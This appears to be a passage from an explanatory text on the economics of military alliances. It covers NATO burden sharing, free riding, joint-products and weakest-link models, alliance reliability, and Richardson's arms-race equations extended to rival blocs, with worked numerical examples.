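Sandler and Murdoch (1990), in *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior*, compared the models for ten NATO allies from 1956 to 1987 and found that the joint-products model did better for all ten. They also tested whether each ally acted alone, as in a Nash equilibrium, or cooperated under a Lindahl scheme, in which each member pays according to how much it values the common good. The evidence favoured separate decisions for five allies and cooperation for none.

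This is good evidence against the pure model but weaker evidence for private benefits. A country might discount its allies' arms because they are far away or because it doubts they would arrive. Its spillins would then be worth less to it than the same amount of income, and the pure model would fail the test even if no country's military spending bought private benefits.

### NATO's change of doctrine

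NATO changed its war plans in the 1960s, which let economists check whether spending changed with them. In the 1950s, the alliance relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional Soviet invasion with a nuclear attack. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said in 1954 that this would make collective security cheaper by putting "less dependence on local defensive power". For European allies, this strategy made nearly all of NATO's protection a public good that the United States was already paying for.

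NATO's threat of massive retaliation became less credible during the 1960s, as the Soviet Union acquired nuclear forces that an American first strike could not destroy (Kugler 1991, *The Great Strategy Debate*). NATO replaced it with flexible response, a doctrine of answering an attack in proportion and escalating if that failed. Any war would probably begin with conventional fighting in Europe, so European allies had more reason to buy forces for their own defence. The doctrine also required conventional and nuclear forces to work together, and a country that neglected its part of the front might invite an attack there. The joint-products model therefore predicts that allies would cut their spending less in response to spillins, or even raise it.

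Murdoch and Sandler tested the prediction on nine allies in *Complementarity, Free Riding, and the Military Expenditures of NATO Allies* (1984). They estimated each ally's spillin coefficient, the change in its spending for every extra unit the other allies spent. Cornes and Sandler report that the results strongly supported the prediction. Harrison adds that the shift towards complementarity appeared among the allies other than the United States.

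The result depends on when the doctrine changed, and accounts differ. NATO (1968) dates the Defence Planning Committee's adoption of the new concept to 12 December 1967. Cornes and Sandler put its introduction in 1973, and Harrison cites an announcement by the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, in 1974. Armies take years to follow a change of plan, so a late effect is plausible. But a later date makes it harder to separate the doctrine's effect from that of other events in the early 1970s.

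Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, explains part of the change differently. He found that the link between an ally's size and its burden had weakened until it was no longer statistically significant. He attributed this to Greece, Turkey and Portugal pursuing more private goods, and to closer cooperation among the other European allies. He thought this cooperation came from Europe's growing interdependence in general, since the cooperation hadn't given the Europeans a credible defence of their own. On his account, private benefits explain the unusual spending of three countries, while NATO as a whole still produces a nearly pure public good.

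The raw figures are also inconclusive. Fang and Ramsay (2010), in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*, note that American spending on NATO fell during the détente of the 1970s while the other allies' spending rose. They present this as a puzzle for the economic theory, but allies would spend more as America spent less if they treated American arms as a substitute for their own. The evidence for complementarity comes only from estimates that adjust for other influences on each country's budget, so it is only as reliable as those adjustments.

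Sandler and Murdoch expected free riding to return in the 1980s, when the United States, Britain and France modernised their nuclear forces. NATO also adopted a plan in 1984 to hit the enemy's rear forces with precision weapons, which made troops all along the front less important. Harrison's figures fit this. The United States' share of the alliance's military spending rose from 55.1% in 1980 to 72.0% in 1985, while its estimated share of the benefits rose only from 31.1% to 34.1%. However, a large American build-up would raise the American share of spending even if no ally cut its budget in response.

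In *Flexible Response 2.0*, Peters and Keay (2026) propose that NATO's European members take primary responsibility for deterring a major conventional war, while the United States maintains nuclear forces in the region. If the joint-products model is right, this would give the European allies more reason to spend. The incentive would be stronger for Estonia, whose spending would protect its own border, than for Portugal, whose spending would mostly protect other allies.

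### The alliances before 1914

Before nuclear weapons, an ally's army was usually a poorer substitute for one's own. In *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880-1914*, Conybeare and Sandler (1990) applied the joint-products model to the two blocs that formed before the First World War, the Entente (France, Russia and Britain) and the Triple Alliance (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy). They found that, over time, a country's military effort was more often a complement to its allies' efforts than a substitute for them, though there was some free riding.

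Austria-Hungary was most exposed in the Balkans, where Germany could do little to help, so German divisions couldn't replace Austrian ones. Its other ally, Italy, was more of a threat than a help, and the two were at war by 1915.

The division of costs also looks quite different from NATO's. Fang and Ramsay note that Britain and Germany were richer than Russia and Austria-Hungary but contributed less to their alliances. Harrison reports that the political scientist Wallace Thies found a similar pattern when he studied seven alliances from before 1945. In five of them, the allies couldn't easily reach each other's territory, and the smaller and poorer partners tended to carry the heavier burdens. The exceptions were Belgium and Czechoslovakia, whose locations let them rely on France.

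These findings complicate the test for telling allies from adversaries. In Harrison's version, a country that arms more when another does is behaving as a rival, but an ally whose forces work well with the other's would do the same. Austria-Hungary may have matched Italian spending because it feared Italy, whereas NATO members in the 1970s may have matched each other's because they expected to fight side by side. The coefficient would be positive in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the forces were for.

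### Could any spending pattern refute the model?

The model's flexibility is also its main weakness, because it can explain any response to allies' arming. If a country cuts its spending, an economist can conclude that the shared output matters most to it. If it doesn't react, the economist can conclude that the private output dominates, and if it spends more, that the outputs are complements. These explanations are circular when the spending is the only evidence of the private benefits.

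One approach is to measure the benefits separately. Economists have estimated each ally's share of NATO's benefits from its share of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders, and compared it with its share of the costs. GDP stands for the industry that the alliance protects, and population for the lives. Solomon, an economist, criticized the inclusion of borders, and Sandler has defended it. These measures are independent of the spending they are meant to explain, but they count what a country has to lose, much of which the whole alliance protects, so they can't isolate the private benefits.

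A measure of allies' benefits can easily lose its independence from their burdens. In *Three Essays on Institutional Design and the Provision of Public Goods*, Zoroğlu (2025) built a new measure for NATO's European members from GDP, population and closeness to Russia's borders. He recommends it partly because it matches their actual burdens better than the usual indicators. That may make it a useful benchmark, but a measure chosen because it matches burdens can't also be evidence that benefits determine those burdens.

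Private benefits also weaken the evidence for the older theory. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* took America's high burden as a sign that small allies exploit large ones. *Free-riding in alliances* objects that large countries have wider military interests and would spend more anyway. Fang and Ramsay offer another explanation, that whoever starts a joint action pays most of its cost. They acknowledge that their explanation and the one based on size fit America's Cold War record equally well.

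The model can still be refuted if its users state their predictions beforehand. Murdoch and Sandler's study of flexible response came close to this, because the change of doctrine gave them a reason, independent of the budgets, to expect the coefficient to rise, and a fall would have counted against them.

A country that loses a private reason to arm offers another test, because its burden should fall and it should respond more to its allies. Portugal seems ideal, since it gave up its African colonies in the mid-1970s. But Oneal left it out of his main comparisons, even for the later years, because he thought its military governments had distorted its spending after 1975.

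## How much of an ally's arsenal counts

A country may keep its own forces for their private benefits, but also because it discounts its allies' arms. It may discount them because of the way separate forces combine or because it doubts that help would arrive. An ally's arms can therefore replace a country's own to varying degrees, and the degree can be measured.

### Four ways to add up an alliance

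Suppose three allies hold 10, 4 and 1 units of arms. An aggregation rule describes how these contributions combine into a level of protection. The models so far add them up, but other rules are possible.

| Aggregation rule | Protection | Effect of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 for everyone | Adds 1, whoever buys it |
| Weighted sum, with allies' arms counting half | 12.5, 9.5 and 8 | Adds 1 for the buyer and 0.5 for each ally |
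| Best shot (the largest contribution) | 10 for everyone | Adds 1 only if the largest ally buys it |
| Weakest link (the smallest contribution) | 1 for everyone | Adds 1 only if the smallest ally buys it |

Under the sum rule, any ally can raise the total, though each would rather another did. The ally that values defence most has the strongest reason to raise it. If allied arms count only half as much as a country's own, the smallest ally has 8 units of protection instead of 15, so it has more reason to buy its own arms.

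The best-shot rule, which counts only the largest arsenal in the alliance, suits a nuclear threat. If one ally's arsenal is enough to deter an attack, a smaller one adds little. Under this rule, the two smaller allies could scrap everything they have without losing any protection, and the middle one would have to buy seven more units before it made a difference.

Weakest link suits the earlier example of a chain of radar stations. The larger allies could cut their arms to 1 unit and be no less safe. They could also help the smallest ally catch up, since three units given to it would raise everyone's protection to 4. (Restrictions on selling AI chips can pose a similar problem, because a buyer needs only one willing seller.)

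*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the usual shortage of a public good is much milder under weakest link and worse under best shot. The earlier formula shows why. Under the sum rule, two countries with incomes of 100 end up with a total of 10.5, when the efficient total is 20. Under best shot, one spends 10, as it would alone, and the other spends nothing, so they have 10 instead of the efficient 20. Under weakest link, neither can rely on the other to make up for a cut. If both spend 10, they have 10 units of protection, which is efficient because one more unit would cost each country 1 and be worth only 1 to each.

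Under weakest link, however, two allies can get stuck at low spending just because each expects little of the other. If one country spends only 6, the other has no reason to spend more than 6, and any equal amounts up to 10 are a Nash equilibrium. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studied milder "weaker link" cases, which lie between weakest link and the plain sum, and found that each has only one equilibrium.

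Glenn Harrison and Jack Hirshleifer tested the sum, best-shot and weakest-link rules on people who contributed in turn. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

It is harder to tell which rule a real alliance follows. Under best shot, a country should respond to its best-armed ally, and under weakest link to its worst-armed one. *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances* (Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler, 1994) adds both rules to the joint-products model and tests which fits NATO, the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union's alliance in eastern Europe) and the two blocs that formed before 1914, the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente. Best shot fitted the Triple Alliance, and weakest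 link fitted the Triple Entente.

Both results make some sense. Germany was by far the strongest member of the Triple Alliance, whereas France and Russia each had to hold a separate front, and a collapse on either would have freed German troops for the other. But the result for the Triple Alliance is hard to reconcile with Austria-Hungary's heavy spending, because under best shot a weaker ally's arms are redundant. Austria-Hungary's own reasons to arm in the Balkans could explain that spending. The test also compares only two extreme rules, so the better one may still not describe an alliance very well.

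### Whether the help would come

All these sums rest on the assumption that allies will fight. Brett Ashley Leeds estimated in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that countries fulfil their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. Using updated data and different coding rules, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025) that countries honoured only about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over the past two centuries.

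These figures probably understate how reliable alliances are in general. An enemy is more likely to attack a country whose allies look doubtful, so the most dependable alliances may never be tested. But the political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that allies are more likely to break their commitments in riskier environments, which is when their help matters most.

An ally may be willing to fight in one war and not in another. Carnegie India (2025) recommends that the United States consider its allies' political will as well as their contributions. It points out that Japan can grow more worried about China without adopting Washington's preferred strategy towards it.

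Even a willing ally can have its forces in the wrong place. Economists often allow for this by giving nearby allies more weight. For example, if the weight is one divided by the distance between capitals, an ally 500 km away counts four times as much as one 2,000 km away. The weighting may make little difference, since George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, got very similar results with and without distance weights.

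Forces also have to be able to work together. An ally's shells are of little use to an army whose guns can't fire them, and its aircraft can't support troops they can't reach by radio.

### The weight on allied arms

All these discounts affect one quantity, the weight on allied arms, or w. This is how much a country cuts its own desired arms for each unit that its allies hold:

desired arms = arms it would hold alone − w × allies' arms

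So w is the slope of the country's reaction function with the sign reversed. If w is 1, the country counts allied arms fully and cuts one unit of its own for every unit its allies hold. If w is 0, it ignores allied arms, and if w is below 0, it arms more when its allies do. In the opening case of two equal allies, w was 0.5. In the pure public-good example it was 0.9, and in the joint-products example it was about 0.3 for the richer ally and less than 0.1 for the poorer. Under weakest link, w is −1 while a country is matching its ally.

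Distrust lowers w, though private benefits can also lower it. In the pure public-good example, a country with an income of 100 and an ally that holds 5 units buys 5.5 units itself. Suppose the country is certain that only two-thirds of any allied force could reach it in time. Each allied unit then counts as two-thirds of one of its own, w falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the country buys 7 units.

Now suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the whole allied force comes and a one-in-three chance that none of it does. On average the same amount of help arrives, but the country now buys about 7.5 because it might have to fight alone. Over those first 5 units, w averages only about 0.5, and it then falls as the ally arms further. With this formula, the country never buys less than about 3.6, however large its ally's forces are, because those forces are no use if they stay at home.

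Having several allies reduces this risk. If three allies each had a two-in-three chance of coming and decided independently, the chance that none came would be 1 in 27. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* presents evidence that countries choose alliances to spread this risk, as an investor spreads money over risky shares. But allies who face the same enemy may well back out for the same reason, and then extra allies help much less.

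### Democratic allies

If reliability matters, countries should cut their arms more when they trust their allies more. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, thought this could explain why some studies found that allies replace a country's own arms and others found the opposite. They argued that democracies are more reliable allies because voters may punish, at the next election, a leader who breaks a promise, and because a new government can't easily drop a pact that a legislature has ratified.

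They tested this with 5,889 yearly observations of countries from 1950 to 2001. For each observation, they recorded whether a democracy had promised to defend the country and whether a non-democracy had. They compared military spending, allowing for the previous year's spending, national income, wars, the country's own form of government and its rivals' spending.

Defence pacts as a whole made no difference to spending, but a pact with a democracy was associated with about 5% lower spending, and a pact with a non-democracy with about 3% higher spending. In a simpler comparison, 53% of countries reduced their burden in the five years after forming a pact with a democracy, compared with 35% after a pact with a non-democracy and 34% of countries that formed no alliance.

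A 5% cut grows over time because each year's budget starts from the last one. In DiGiuseppe and Poast's simulation, a country with a democratic ally spends 39% less after 20 years than one with no allies. This figure is less certain than the 5%, because it depends heavily on how strongly one year's budget carries over into the next. When they estimated the carry-over by another method, it was weaker, and the estimated immediate cut was larger, at 17.6%.

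The lower spending remained when DiGiuseppe and Poast accounted for NATO and for American protection, so neither fully explains it. The higher spending among allies of non-democracies was less robust and seems to come partly from the Warsaw Pact. They also found that countries with low military spending were more likely to have democratic allies in the first place. When they used a model that allowed for influence in both directions, democratic pacts still went with lower spending.

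The main dispute is whether democracy itself makes an ally reliable. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies are no more reliable than other countries in equally dangerous surroundings. Peaceful regions tend to produce democracies, and countries there also need fewer arms. DiGiuseppe and Poast accounted for rivals' spending and how democratic a country's neighbourhood was, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because neither measures danger perfectly.

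In another version, DiGiuseppe and Poast measured how much a country's allies spent, not just whether it had any, which comes closer to measuring w. Their estimates imply that if a country's democratic allies doubled their combined spending, it would spend about 0.3% less at first and nearly 3% less in the long run. If its non-democratic allies doubled theirs, it would eventually spend about 2% more. So w is positive for democratic allies and negative for non-democratic ones, but small in both cases.

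*A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) estimates a larger response for NATO. If all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, a member cuts its own by about 0.016% at once and by 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years.

w compares amounts, so these percentages aren't values of w. Suppose a country spends 10 billion and its allies spend 1,000 billion. If the allies add 1% (10 billion) and the country cuts 0.3% (30 million), its w is only 0.003. A small country with large allies must have a low w over any wide range of their spending, because it has so little to cut. It can still free ride enough to matter for its own budget.

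The value of w may also depend on what the allies buy. In *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) found that NATO members free ride most on equipment, less on operations and maintenance, and still less on personnel.

### American signals of support

DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, argue that a treaty reassures an ally only if its protector keeps showing support in other ways. They give the example of South Korea, which announced a 10% increase in military spending after Donald Trump cancelled joint exercises in 2018. Whether the protector is a democracy can't explain why an ally's confidence in it rises and falls.

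They tested this on countries other than the major powers between 1960 and 2010. For each country and year, they used a score for American support that combined troop deployments, nuclear deployments, arms transfers, joint exercises, leaders' visits and public statements. They then estimated how much a defence pact with the United States changed a country's burden at each level of support.

With few signals of support, a pact made almost no difference to military spending. At the 90th percentile of support scores, countries with a pact spent about 0.9% of GDP less than countries without one. An armed dispute with another country added only about 0.1% of GDP. Excluding NATO members barely changed the result. It also held for each type of signal separately, including mere statements, except nuclear deployments.

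The estimates compare countries that have a pact with countries that don't, at the same level of US support. They don't show that an ally spends less when Washington sends it more signals of support. Among allies alone, more support went with slightly higher spending. DiGiuseppe and Shea's explanation is that the United States sends more signals to countries in danger, which also have more reason to arm. They argue that this makes their estimate of the effect conservative.

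They also studied the allies' rivals. If American support deters a rival from starting a war, the rival has less use for an army. Using the same method, they found that rivals of well-supported American allies had lower military burdens than rivals of countries with similar support but no pact. At the high level of support used above, their estimates imply a difference of about 1.6% of the rival's GDP.

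This result suggests that a credible alliance can lead both sides to spend less. But it has the same weakness. Among the rivals of American allies, burdens were higher where the United States sent more signals. The comparison also depends on which countries get strong American support without a pact. Israel is one, and it and its rivals have spent heavily for reasons that have little to do with its lack of a treaty.

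### When the enemy counts more than the partner does

The enemy also has to decide how much of an ally's arsenal to count, and may reach a different answer than the country does. Suppose the country with an income of 100 from the earlier example has an ally that holds 5 units. The enemy prepares to face both at full strength, however much the country trusts its ally.

| Country's estimate of the chance that its ally will fight | Country buys | Arms the enemy counts |
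|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Two in three | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| None | 10 | 15 |

Without the alliance, the enemy would face 10 units. If the country trusts its ally fully, it cuts its own arms so much that the enemy faces only slightly more than before. If it doesn't trust its ally at all, it cuts nothing and the enemy counts 15 units, which looks like a 50% build-up even though the country itself thinks the alliance is worthless. If the enemy responds by arming, the country will want more arms too, and how far this goes depends partly on w.

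This can happen even if neither government is misinformed. Both may put the chance that the ally will fight at two in three. The country keeps extra forces in case the ally stays at home, and the enemy keeps extra forces in case the ally fights.

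## Adding allies to Richardson's arms race equations

When both sides prepare for the worst in this way, each gives the other a reason to arm. Richardson's equations, with a term added for allies, can show the result. The version below is only an illustration, with simple assumptions and invented numbers.

### From two nations to two blocs

Suppose a bloc has n identical members and faces a rival bloc whose arms add up to Y. Each member changes its own arms, x, at the speed

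dx/dt = kY − a(x + w × allies' arms) + g

As before, k is the response to the enemy, a is the drag and g is the grievance. The new parameter, w, is the weight on allied arms. A member stops adjusting when dx/dt is zero. Its arms then equal the level it would hold without allies, (kY + g)/a, minus w times its allies' arms.

An ally's arms cost the country nothing, so the coefficient *a* can't stand for fatigue and expense here. It must be the speed at which a government moves towards the level of arms it wants.

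Adding the members' equations gives the speed at which the bloc's total, X, changes. The terms kY and g each appear n times. Each member's arms appear once as its own and n − 1 times as an ally's. The result is

dX/dt = nkY − a[1 + (n − 1)w]X + ng

If the rival bloc has m members with response l, drag b, grievance h and a weight v on each other's arms, then

dY/dt = mlX − b[1 + (m − 1)v]Y + mh

These are Richardson's two equations with different constants. His race settles if the product of the drags exceeds the product of the responses, so the race between blocs settles if

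ab[1 + (n − 1)w][1 + (m − 1)v] > nmkl

provided both brackets are positive.

If allies ignore each other's arms, w and v are 0 and both brackets equal 1. Every member then responds to the whole enemy bloc as if it had to fight alone. The product of the drags must be more than four times the product of the responses for two pairs of allies, and more than 25 times for two blocs of five. If allies count each other's arms in full, w and v are 1 and the brackets equal n and m. These cancel the n and m on the right, so blocs that pool their arms completely face Richardson's condition for two single nations, ab > kl.

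### A race between two pairs of allies

Suppose there are two allies on each side. Every country has a drag of 1 a year, a response of 0.6 and a grievance of 1, and puts the same weight, w, on its ally's arms. Two single nations with these constants would settle at 2.5 each. If the blocs settle at all, each bloc's arms total 2/(w − 0.2).

| Weight on allied arms, w | Each bloc's total | The race settles if the response is below |
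|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | Never settles | 0.6 |
| 0 | Never settles | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | Never settles | 0.25 |

To see why w matters, suppose one bloc adds one unit of arms. If w is 0, each of the two countries in the other bloc wants 0.6 units more, so that bloc adds 1.2. The first bloc responds with 1.44, and each round is larger than the last. If w is 1, each country still wants 0.6 units more but is satisfied if its ally holds them, so the other bloc adds only 0.6 in all. The first bloc responds with 0.36, and the race dies down.

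At a weight of 0.5, the unit comes back as 0.64, so the race still settles, but at a much higher level. At 0.2, it comes back as exactly one unit, and both blocs' arms eventually grow at a constant speed. Below 0.2, they grow faster and faster.

Allies whose arms are complements, so that w is below 0, make a runaway race even easier to start. At a weight of −0.5, a response of 0.25 is enough, whereas two single nations could settle with any response below 1. If w is −1/(n − 1) or lower, the first bracket is zero or negative and the allies drive each other's arms up even without an enemy. In larger alliances, weaker matching is enough for this to happen, and for a bloc of five the threshold is −0.25. Real allies would eventually reach a level they didn't want to exceed, as in the earlier example of forces that are useful only in combination, but these equations have no such limit.

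Allies sometimes match each other's arms because they are also rivals. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson 2016) describes how Austria-Hungary and Italy, though formal allies, built fortifications in the Alps and battleships for the Adriatic against each other between 1904 and 1911.

*The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) examines how NATO allies responded to sudden increases in American military spending, using data from 1970 onwards. When the American military spending share rose by one percentage point, the allies raised theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points over the next four years, then returned to their earlier path. That suggests a weight slightly below 0, at least for a while. However, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis found the opposite response in NATO. The allies may also have been reacting to the same events as the United States rather than to American spending.

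### Who holds the arms

The equations for the totals don't show how allies divide the arms between them. In a bloc of two identical allies, subtracting one member's equation from the other's gives

speed at which the gap between them changes = −a(1 − w) × gap

With a drag of 1 and a weight of 0.5, the gap between the allies halves about every 1.4 years, so they end up equal. With a weight of 1, the gap never changes, so the final division depends on what each ally started with. Suppose one starts with 1 unit and the other with none. Their total goes to 2.5, as it would from any starting point, but they end up with 1.75 and 0.75, because both are satisfied with that total no matter who provides it.

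Small differences between the allies then matter a lot. Suppose that in both blocs one ally has a grievance of 1.1 and the other 0.9. At a weight of 0.5, their arms settle at about 3.5 and 3.1. At a weight of 0.9, they settle at about 2.4 and 0.4. At a weight of 1, the gap keeps growing until the less aggrieved ally has no arms and the other has 2.75.

Olson and Zeckhauser's model has the same pattern, with the keener ally paying for everything in the extreme case. Complete pooling therefore gives the calmest race and the least predictable division of its cost. (A calmer race also doesn't guarantee that the allies are better off.)

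### What the alliance replaces

Alliances can amplify an arms race, but they also turn possible enemies into friends. Richardson emphasised this second effect when he treated more than two nations. Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, quotes Richardson's rule that when nations form an alliance, "the defense coefficients between allies sink to zero". A defence coefficient is the response of one nation to another's arms, so allies stop arming against each other. In the terms used here, w rises from below 0 to 0.

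Šiljak proved that such a change can't make a stable race unstable. It makes the race more stable and is likely to lower the level at which every country's arms settle. The proof holds even if the allies still fear each other, as long as they do so less than before. But it assumes that outsiders don't react more strongly to the allies once they join forces. Šiljak acknowledged that they might, and pointed out that the stability condition shows how much more strongly they can react before the race becomes unstable.

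That extra reaction is why the bloc model can give a different answer. In one example, four nations each have a drag of 1, a grievance of 1 and a response of 0.4, which is weaker than before.

| How the four nations line up | Arms of each nation |
|---|---|
| Everyone arms against everyone | Never settles |
| Two separate rivalries, with no alliances | 1.7 |
| Two blocs of two, w = 0 | 5 |
| Two blocs of two, w = 0.4 | 1.7 |
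| Two blocs of two, w = 1 | 0.8 |

Any of these alliances is an improvement on the free-for-all in the first row, and Šiljak analysed that change. But if the nations start with two separate rivalries, an alliance also gives each of them a second enemy. At a weight of 0, their arms triple.

Each unit that the new enemy holds raises the arms a country wants by k/a, and each unit that the new ally holds lowers them by w, so the two effects balance when w equals k/a, which is 0.4 here. When separate rivalries merge into two equal blocs, countries therefore arm more if they are less reassured by an ally's weapon than alarmed by an enemy's. This holds for blocs of any size, provided the race still settles. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of research on friendly and hostile ties, likewise describes a country's own effort in a conflict as rising with the strength of its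 enemies and falling with the strength of its allies.

### Three nations and the fear of a future alliance

An alliance can affect a race before it exists. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, compared three situations:

- **All against all.** Each country fears an alliance of the other two, and the race is infinitely explosive.
- **Two allies against one.** Arms rise until the weaker side approaches the stronger, and then both sides reduce them.
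- **Secret treaties.** One country secretly allies with each of the others and starts to disarm at once. The other two race until the weaker catches up, and then they reduce their arms too.

Hunter concluded that races between two countries would not escalate infinitely if it weren't for the fear of third-party alliances.

Richardson's equations can reproduce the contrast between the first two situations. With drags of 1 and responses of 0.6, any two nations settle at 2.5 units each. If a third nation joins and all three arm against each other, each wants 0.6 more units for every unit that either of the others holds. If all three hold one more unit, each wants 1.2 more, so their arms grow without limit. Smith mentions that three countries may be unstable together even when each pair is stable.

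If two of the three become allies, the race settles again, even at a weight of 0. The allies then hold about 11.4 between them and the third nation holds 7.9. At full weight, each side holds 2.5. As in Hunter's work, the alliance stops the endless escalation, but in this version arms settle at a steady level and needn't fall afterwards.

But Hunter's conclusion is too strong for Richardson's equations in general. If each nation's response is greater than its drag, two nations can escalate forever without a third. If the response is less than half the drag, even three mutual enemies eventually stop escalating. Fear of a third party determines whether the race runs away only when the response is between those two values, as it is in the example, where the response is 0.6.

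*Alliance Building versus Independent Action* (Saperstein, 1992) models the choice between making alliances and arming alone for three identical nations. It uses nonlinear equations in which small disturbances can grow into chaos, and it treats strong chaos as equivalent to a crisis that leads to war. In the model, building alliances always kept the disturbances under control, while independent arming sometimes let them grow.

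According to *Structural balance in complex networks*, Saperstein also argued that the rule "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" provokes war if countries apply it mechanically, because it gathers a coalition against one target and can lock three countries into conflict. Saperstein's two conclusions are compatible if the freedom to change partners keeps the peace.

### If both sides discounted the same arms

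In the bloc model, a country can give little weight to its ally's weapons while the enemy counts all of them. This mismatch causes all of the amplification.

Suppose each country gave the second member of the enemy bloc the same weight as that member's own partner did, so that if the partner counted half of its arms, the enemy would too. A lower weight would then mean less help from an ally but also less threat from the enemy's alliance. The brackets would appear on both sides of the stability condition and cancel, leaving ab > kl whatever the weight, as long as the brackets were positive. In the example with responses of 0.6, the totals would be as follows.

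| Weight on allied arms, w | Total if the enemy counts all arms | Total if the enemy discounts them equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | Never settles | 4.2 |
| 0 | Never settles | 5 |

At a weight of 0, the last column describes two separate rivalries, with a value of 2.5 for each country. An alliance has no effect if neither its members nor the enemy believe in it, but it can start a runaway race if only the enemy does.

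Governments sometimes count other countries' forces together without asking how likely they are to fight together. Smith gives the example of Britain's policy before the First World War of having a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. In 1904, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction. The next two navies, Germany's and Russia's, had 24 and 22. Taken literally, the policy meant adding together the fleets of two countries in opposing alliances.

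France and Russia were allies, and together they also had 39 battleships. But six of Russia's were in the Far East, and its three completed ships in the Black Sea could not easily pass through Turkish waters to the Mediterranean. France could expect little help from those nine in a European war, though a cautious British planner might have counted them all.

### Separate fronts, unequal allies and slow decisions

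The model also assumes that every ally faces the whole enemy bloc. Suppose instead that each responds to only half of it because the two allies guard different borders. The blocs in the example then settle at a total of 5 when w is 0 and 3.3 when w is 0.2, although neither race settled when each ally faced the whole bloc. But an army on one front is a poor substitute for an army on another, so guarding different borders tends to reduce w as well as the threat to each ally. Austria-Hungary had its own arms race with Serbia and Montenegro from 1906, in which German forces were of limited use.

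Allies can differ in size without changing the bloc's total. If one has a response of 0.7 and the other 0.5, their responses still add up to 1.2, and at a weight of 0.5 the total is still 6.7. But the arms are split much less equally, with about 4.7 held by the larger ally and 2 by the smaller. If the smaller ally's response were low enough, that ally would hold no arms, and the formula for the total would no longer apply.

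Differences in trust have a bigger effect. Suppose one ally in each bloc counts its partner's arms in full and the other ignores its partner's arms. The average weight is 0.5, but the blocs settle at 2.5 because the distrustful ally supplies all the arms. If the allies all half-trusted each other, the blocs would settle at 6.7, because both allies in each bloc would keep a reserve and the enemy would respond to both reserves. So an alliance's average weight can be a poor guide to how it will behave in an arms race.

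The equations also assume that governments respond at once. In practice, governments have to gather intelligence, get budgets through parliament and wait for factories to deliver. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, worked out how long the delay can be before a race that would otherwise settle begins to swing up and down. Their threshold is a third of the one Hill had calculated earlier.

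For two single nations with drags of 1 and responses of 0.6, the formula gives a limit of about a year. For the totals of two fully pooled blocs, the limit is only about six months. Each ally corrects for its partner's arms as well as its own, so if both use old figures, they correct the same shortfall twice. Full pooling therefore restores Richardson's condition for stability but makes the race more sensitive to slow decisions.

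### Richardson's two alliances, 1909–13

Richardson never faced the problem of choosing a weight when he studied the race before the First World War, because he added the allies' budgets together. His reason was that combining nations smooths the statistics. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces the budgets, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | All four | Franco-Russian lead over the other two |
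|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 | 51.3 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 | 44.4 |

Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's reaction when he plotted the total's growth against its size and got a nearly straight line. He was "incredulous" at the fit, and decided that foreign politics at the time had been somewhere "between the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

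Extended downwards, the line also implies a threshold, with zero growth at a total of £194 million. By then, Richardson had redefined x as threats minus cooperation, so that trade and other friendly contacts could offset some of the arms. He took £194 million as the amount of military spending that the goodwill between the alliances could have offset. They spent £199 million in 1909, "and so began an arms race which led to World War I". On this account, Europe would have stayed at peace if the alliances had spent about £5 million less, which is a strong conclusion to draw from extending a line through four points.

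Later critics objected more to Richardson's methods than to his idea. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, called the methods crude and warned against trusting good fits to short arms races. With six observations and four explanatory variables, for example, a model has to account for more than 99% of the variation to be statistically significant. Richardson's line accounts for about 99.9% with only one explanatory variable, so luck is probably not the main problem.

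Pooling is a bigger problem, because the line that fits Richardson's equations so well describes only the sum of the two sides' budgets. The difference between the budgets contradicts the equations. If both sides had the same response and drag, as Richardson assumed, the Franco-Russian lead should have moved towards a fixed level in smaller and smaller steps, because the side that is ahead has more drag and less to respond to. Instead, the lead grew by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, and then shrank by 6.9.

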